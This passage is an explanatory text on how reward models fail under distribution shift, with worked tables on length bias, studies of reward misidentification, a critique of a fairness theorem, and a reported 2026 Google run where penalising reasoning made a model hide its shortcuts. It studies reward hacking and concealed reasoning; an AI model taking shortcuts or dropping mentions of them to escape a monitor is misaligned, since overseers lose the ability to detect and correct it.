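Developers test an evaluator on existing responses, but a policy in training writes new ones. Independence, separation and sufficiency each hold or fail on a particular set of responses, so a reward model can satisfy them on its preference data and violate them on the policy's outputs. The change from preference data to policy outputs is an example of distribution shift. The reward model helps cause this shift, because training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores highly.

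### A gap that opens during training

In the running example, where length matches quality in 80% of responses, the reward q − 0.6l has the same average for long and short responses. The table shows how training a policy on this reward affects that balance. It uses the exact solution given earlier, in which training multiplies the probability of each response by exp(r/β). A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The last column gives the trained policy's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model.

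| β | Long responses | Good responses | Average reward, long minus short | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 49% | 66% | −0.09 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 79% | −0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 98% | −0.58 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 1% | almost 100% | −0.60 | 2.23 |

The reward function is the same in every row. The gap was zero at first only because most long responses were good, which offset the penalty on length. Once the policy writes good responses at both lengths, nothing offsets the penalty. The share of long responses has barely changed at β = 1, so a developer who checked only after light training would see little wrong.

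The full criteria, which compare whole distributions, hold up better under training than constraints that compare only averages. Among responses to one prompt that have the same reward, training multiplies every probability by the same factor, so the proportion of long responses among them doesn't change. If reward was independent of length before training, that proportion was the same at every reward level, so the overall proportion doesn't change either, and reward remains independent of length. Similar reasoning shows that separation and sufficiency also still hold.

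This guarantee requires the criterion to hold exactly, for each prompt, on the starting model's own responses. Developers usually check it only approximately, on a preference dataset whose responses may come from other models. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains an odd phrase that adds two points to the reward. With 128 responses per batch, only about one batch in 80 would include the phrase, so it would barely affect a penalty on statistical dependence. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the phrase by e²⁰, or about 485 million, so the phrase ends up in more than 99.99% of responses.

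A criterion can also continue to hold without helping. The reward that is 1 for good long responses and bad short ones, and 0 otherwise, stays independent of length throughout training. But strong optimisation leaves only those two kinds of response, so the share of short responses that are good falls from 20% to zero.

### A tenth of a point per hundred tokens

A small leftover weight on length can become decisive in the same way. Suppose the reward is r = q + 0.001t, where t is the number of tokens. A bad response then needs 1,000 extra tokens to score as high as a good one. Assume also that half of the starting model's responses are good, and that length is unrelated to quality and normally distributed with a mean of 500 tokens and a standard deviation of 200. In a pair with one good and one bad response, the bad one is more than 1,000 tokens longer only about once in 5,000 pairs, so the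 reward ranks 99.98% of such pairs correctly.

| β | Good responses | Average length | Share of the reward's variance due to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 500 tokens | 14% |
| 1 | 73% | 540 tokens | 17% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 900 tokens | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | almost 100% | 2,500 tokens | almost 100% |

In this example, quality can't exceed 1, but length has no limit. When nearly every response is good, the policy can raise its reward only by writing more. On a question it can't answer correctly, this is true from the start, and a wrong answer of 1,600 tokens gets a higher reward than a correct one of 500.

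Counterfactual invariance protects better because it constrains the reward function itself, whatever the mix of responses. Two versions of a response that differ only in length get the same reward, so training multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the ratio between them unchanged. The policy may still write longer answers on average if longer answers are better, as it did under the reward r = q.

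But the invariance has to hold on the policy's new outputs too. The formal definition allows exceptions with probability zero, which can include responses that never occur in the data. In practice, a reward model might learn to ignore the words "Yes, you are right." but still reward a compliment phrased in a way that doesn't appear in the training data.

### Rewards that predict well and train badly

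An early demonstration used simulated robots, for which the true reward was known. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) added varying amounts of noise to an expert policy to get better and worse attempts at each task. They used the true reward to label pairs of attempts and trained a reward model on 52,326 preferences. Then they trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

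| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

Tien and colleagues call it reward misidentification when a learned reward has low test error but produces poor behaviour when a policy optimises it. The learned rewards gave the failing policies higher scores than the successful ones, so weak training of the policies can't explain the failures. In the reaching task, the reward model correctly scored a folded arm below an arm that reached the target, but it scored an arm that folded and then spun very fast above both.

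In the feeding task, nearly all the attempts brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favour a smaller signed difference between the positions of spoon and mouth, when it should have favoured a smaller distance. The two agree in front of the face, so almost no example in the data could reveal the mistake. Behind the head the signed difference is negative, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved past the mouth. None of the penalties on named attributes would have prevented this, since the reward should depend on the spoon's position.

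Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles and angular velocities, from the reward model greatly improved the reaching policy but raised validation accuracy only slightly. In some experiments, higher validation accuracy went with a worse policy, so ranking accuracy on a benchmark is a poor guide to what a policy will learn.

In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) found the same failure in small grid worlds. In one task, an agent walks to a goal while carrying a glass of water, which ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water accompanies success in the data. A reward model that learns to score still water highly will reward an agent for stopping anywhere. Over five runs of each task, the training methods differed mainly in how often the reward model learned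 the wrong goal.

Studies of language models can rarely repeat Tien and colleagues' comparison, because open-ended text has no true reward function. The nearest evidence is consistent with their findings, and comes from Shapira and colleagues' work on sycophancy and Yang and colleagues' work on a mathematics policy trained with InfoRM. The harm may also extend beyond the task. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, cites a finding by Anthropic that models which learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks later showed misaligned behaviour elsewhere. Those tasks don't test a reward model learned from preferences, so the finding is better evidence about the consequences of a faulty reward than about its cause.

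### Does a fairer reward produce a fairer policy?

Choi and colleagues claim to prove that it does for FARO, their method of training a reward model under a fairness constraint. Their theorem compares two policies that start from the same model and use the same β. One trains on the constrained reward and the other on a plain reward fitted to the same data. If Δ is the disparity between groups, the theorem states that

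Δ(policy from fair reward) ≤ Δ(policy from plain reward) + ε,

where ε is a small error that comes from imperfect training of the reward model.

The proof doesn't justify its claim that a smaller disparity in the reward must give a smaller disparity in the policy. It correctly starts from the fact that, for a given prompt, a larger difference in reward between two responses produces a larger change in their relative probability. But the policy's behaviour also depends on the starting model, which the fairness constraint doesn't account for.

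A counterexample needs only two answers, A and B, and two groups of users. The starting model gives answer A to 80% of the first group and 50% of the second. Raters in the first group prefer A half the time, and raters in the second prefer it 80% of the time. With β = 1, the policies give answer A this often:

| | First group | Second group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
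| Trained on the plain reward | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Trained on the fair reward | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The plain reward scores both answers equally for the first group and puts A ahead by ln 4, or 1.39 points, for the second. That lead happens to correct the starting model's imbalance. FARO's parity constraint requires the reward model to have the same average confidence in the preferred answer for both groups. In the first group, this average is 50% whatever the scores, because the raters are evenly split. The second group's average can match it only if both answers score the same, so the fair reward scores the answers equally in both groups and the policy keeps the starting model's imbalance.

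The theorem also fails if disparity means unequal agreement with raters, which is closer to what FARO constrains. Suppose raters favour A 90% of the time in one group and 70% in another of equal size, while the starting model gives A 20% and 80% of the time. Again with β = 1, the plain reward leads to a policy that agrees with raters 65% of the time in the first group and 66% in the second. The best-fitting reward with exact parity leads to 35% and 68%. Parity in agreement does carry over to the policy in the special case where the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 1, because the policy's probabilities are then the same as the reward model's.

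Choi and colleagues also give a bound that applies to any reward:

Δ(trained policy) ≤ Δ(starting model) + √(2 · divergence).

The bound limits how much less fair a policy can become based on how far it moves from its starting point. A gap between two probabilities can't exceed 1, and the added term reaches 1 when the divergence reaches 0.5, so the bound is uninformative from that point on. In the first table of this section, the divergence is already 1.50 at β = 0.2.

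The bound can also fail for small groups if the divergence is an average over all prompts. Suppose that 10% of prompts come from one group, and that training raises the frequency of answer A from 50% to 65% for that group alone. The average divergence is then 0.0046, so the bound allows a gap of about 10 points, but the actual gap is 15. Calculating the divergence separately for each group corrects this.

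The main FARO experiments use the reward model only to choose among answers, so they don't show whether the constraints hold once a policy is trained against it. A developer who wants a fair policy has to measure the fairness of the policy itself.

### When a penalty reached the written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, which the evaluator was meant to ignore. Taking a shortcut, also known as reward hacking, means earning reward without doing the task as intended. The penalty was supposed to discourage shortcuts, but a model can also avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer writing about them.

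Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

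The 61% fall therefore greatly overstates any improvement. If the 26% rise fairly measures the increase in shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. An overseer who relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have caught nearly 89% of them at the start and less than 64% at the end.

Mentions of the shortcut in the reasoning were an effect of the shortcut and, at first, a reliable sign of it, so an evaluator that penalised them would have looked accurate on the early outputs. But the evaluator wasn't counterfactually invariant to mentions, since deleting the mention alone removed the penalty. The policy could therefore score better by deleting a sentence, which is easier than solving the task honestly.

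After Google stopped showing the evaluator the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This supports the explanation that the penalty caused the fall, although the comparison is with one small run that was not part of any production model. Dragan and Popa cite the incident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The incident is also a case where unawareness is a sensible remedy, because written reasoning, unlike the length of a response, is a separate text that a developer can leave out of the evaluator's input. Leaving it out preserves the reasoning as evidence for detecting shortcuts, but doesn't by itself make the policy take fewer of them.

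### Retraining on the policy's own outputs

The most direct response to distribution shift is to collect new comparisons from the current policy and retrain the reward model on them. If the policy has started to pad its answers, labellers will see the padding and can mark it down. Tien and colleagues also suggest data with better coverage and methods that collect feedback repeatedly. In the feeding task, a few labelled attempts with the spoon behind the head would have exposed the error.

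If a developer waits too long to retrain the reward model, the policy no longer produces the comparisons that retraining requires. In the example with the reward q − 0.6l, the useful pairs contain two equally good responses of different length. They make up 16% of random pairs before training and 32% at β = 0.5, but only 2% at β = 0.1, where almost every response is short. New labels would contain little evidence that long answers are just as good. The developer could retrain earlier or mix in responses from previous versions of the policy.

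Choosing which attempts to compare can also help. Chen and colleagues used a reward model that represents its own uncertainty, and requested labels for the attempts expected to reduce that uncertainty most. Each new attempt went into a single ranking, so a few questions yielded many preference pairs. In a grid world with lava, the average return rose from 8.7 to 17.7. The method had a higher average than ordinary training in all six tasks, but the improvement was negligible in one and small in another, and the statistical evidence was not strong. The method also selects from a fixed pool, so it can't obtain labels for a behaviour that no attempt in the pool contains.

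Retraining also assumes that labellers can recognise the new fault. If a policy has learned to write wrong answers that look right, labellers will mark them as correct in the new data.

### Limiting how far the policy moves

A developer can also raise β or stop training early, but this slows improvement in quality as well as the growth of a spurious attribute. In the example with 0.1 points per 100 tokens, β = 1 keeps the average length to 540 tokens but leaves 27% of the responses bad.

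The limit also doesn't protect well against rare responses with very high scores. Moving all of the policy's probability to responses with the odd phrase, which occurs in one response in 10,000, incurs a penalty of β · ln 10,000. When β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points, less than half of the phrase's two-point bonus. A β above about 0.22 would make the penalty for a complete move larger than the bonus, but a developer who doesn't know about the phrase wouldn't know to set β that high.

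Tracking particular attributes during training is more informative than tracking total divergence. At each checkpoint, a developer can sample outputs, edit one attribute at a time and see whether the evaluator's score changes. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in the policy. Together, these methods could distinguish a policy that grows wordier because length itself is rewarded from one that grows wordier because good answers need more words.

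### Building the constraint into the function

Some constraints hold for every possible input because of how the developer computes the score. The simplest removes a variable before scoring, for instance by stripping bold text and lists from each response. A second approach scores several versions of the response and uses the average:

r̄(x, y) = average over z of r(x, y(z)),

where y(z) is the response with the attribute set to z. If the attribute is whether a text uses "he" or "she", both versions of a response lead to the same two texts and so to the same average, however unlike the training data they are.

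This works when edits are reversible. Length is harder, because shortening an answer and then lengthening it seldom restores the original, so two answers that differ only in length could end up with different sets of versions. Where the reward is a sum of terms, as in rubric-based rewards, a developer can instead cap one term, such as length. If length can add at most 0.2 points, padding can't outweigh a 1-point difference in quality.

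Constraining the policy instead of the reward targets what people will actually use, but it can make the policy useless. *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them* (2023) describes a model of college admissions in which a policy that satisfies counterfactual fairness has to ignore grades and decide at random. Admitting the average applicant has negative value in this model, so the best such policy admits nobody. A language model under an equally strict constraint might satisfy it by refusing every request or giving everyone the same empty answer.
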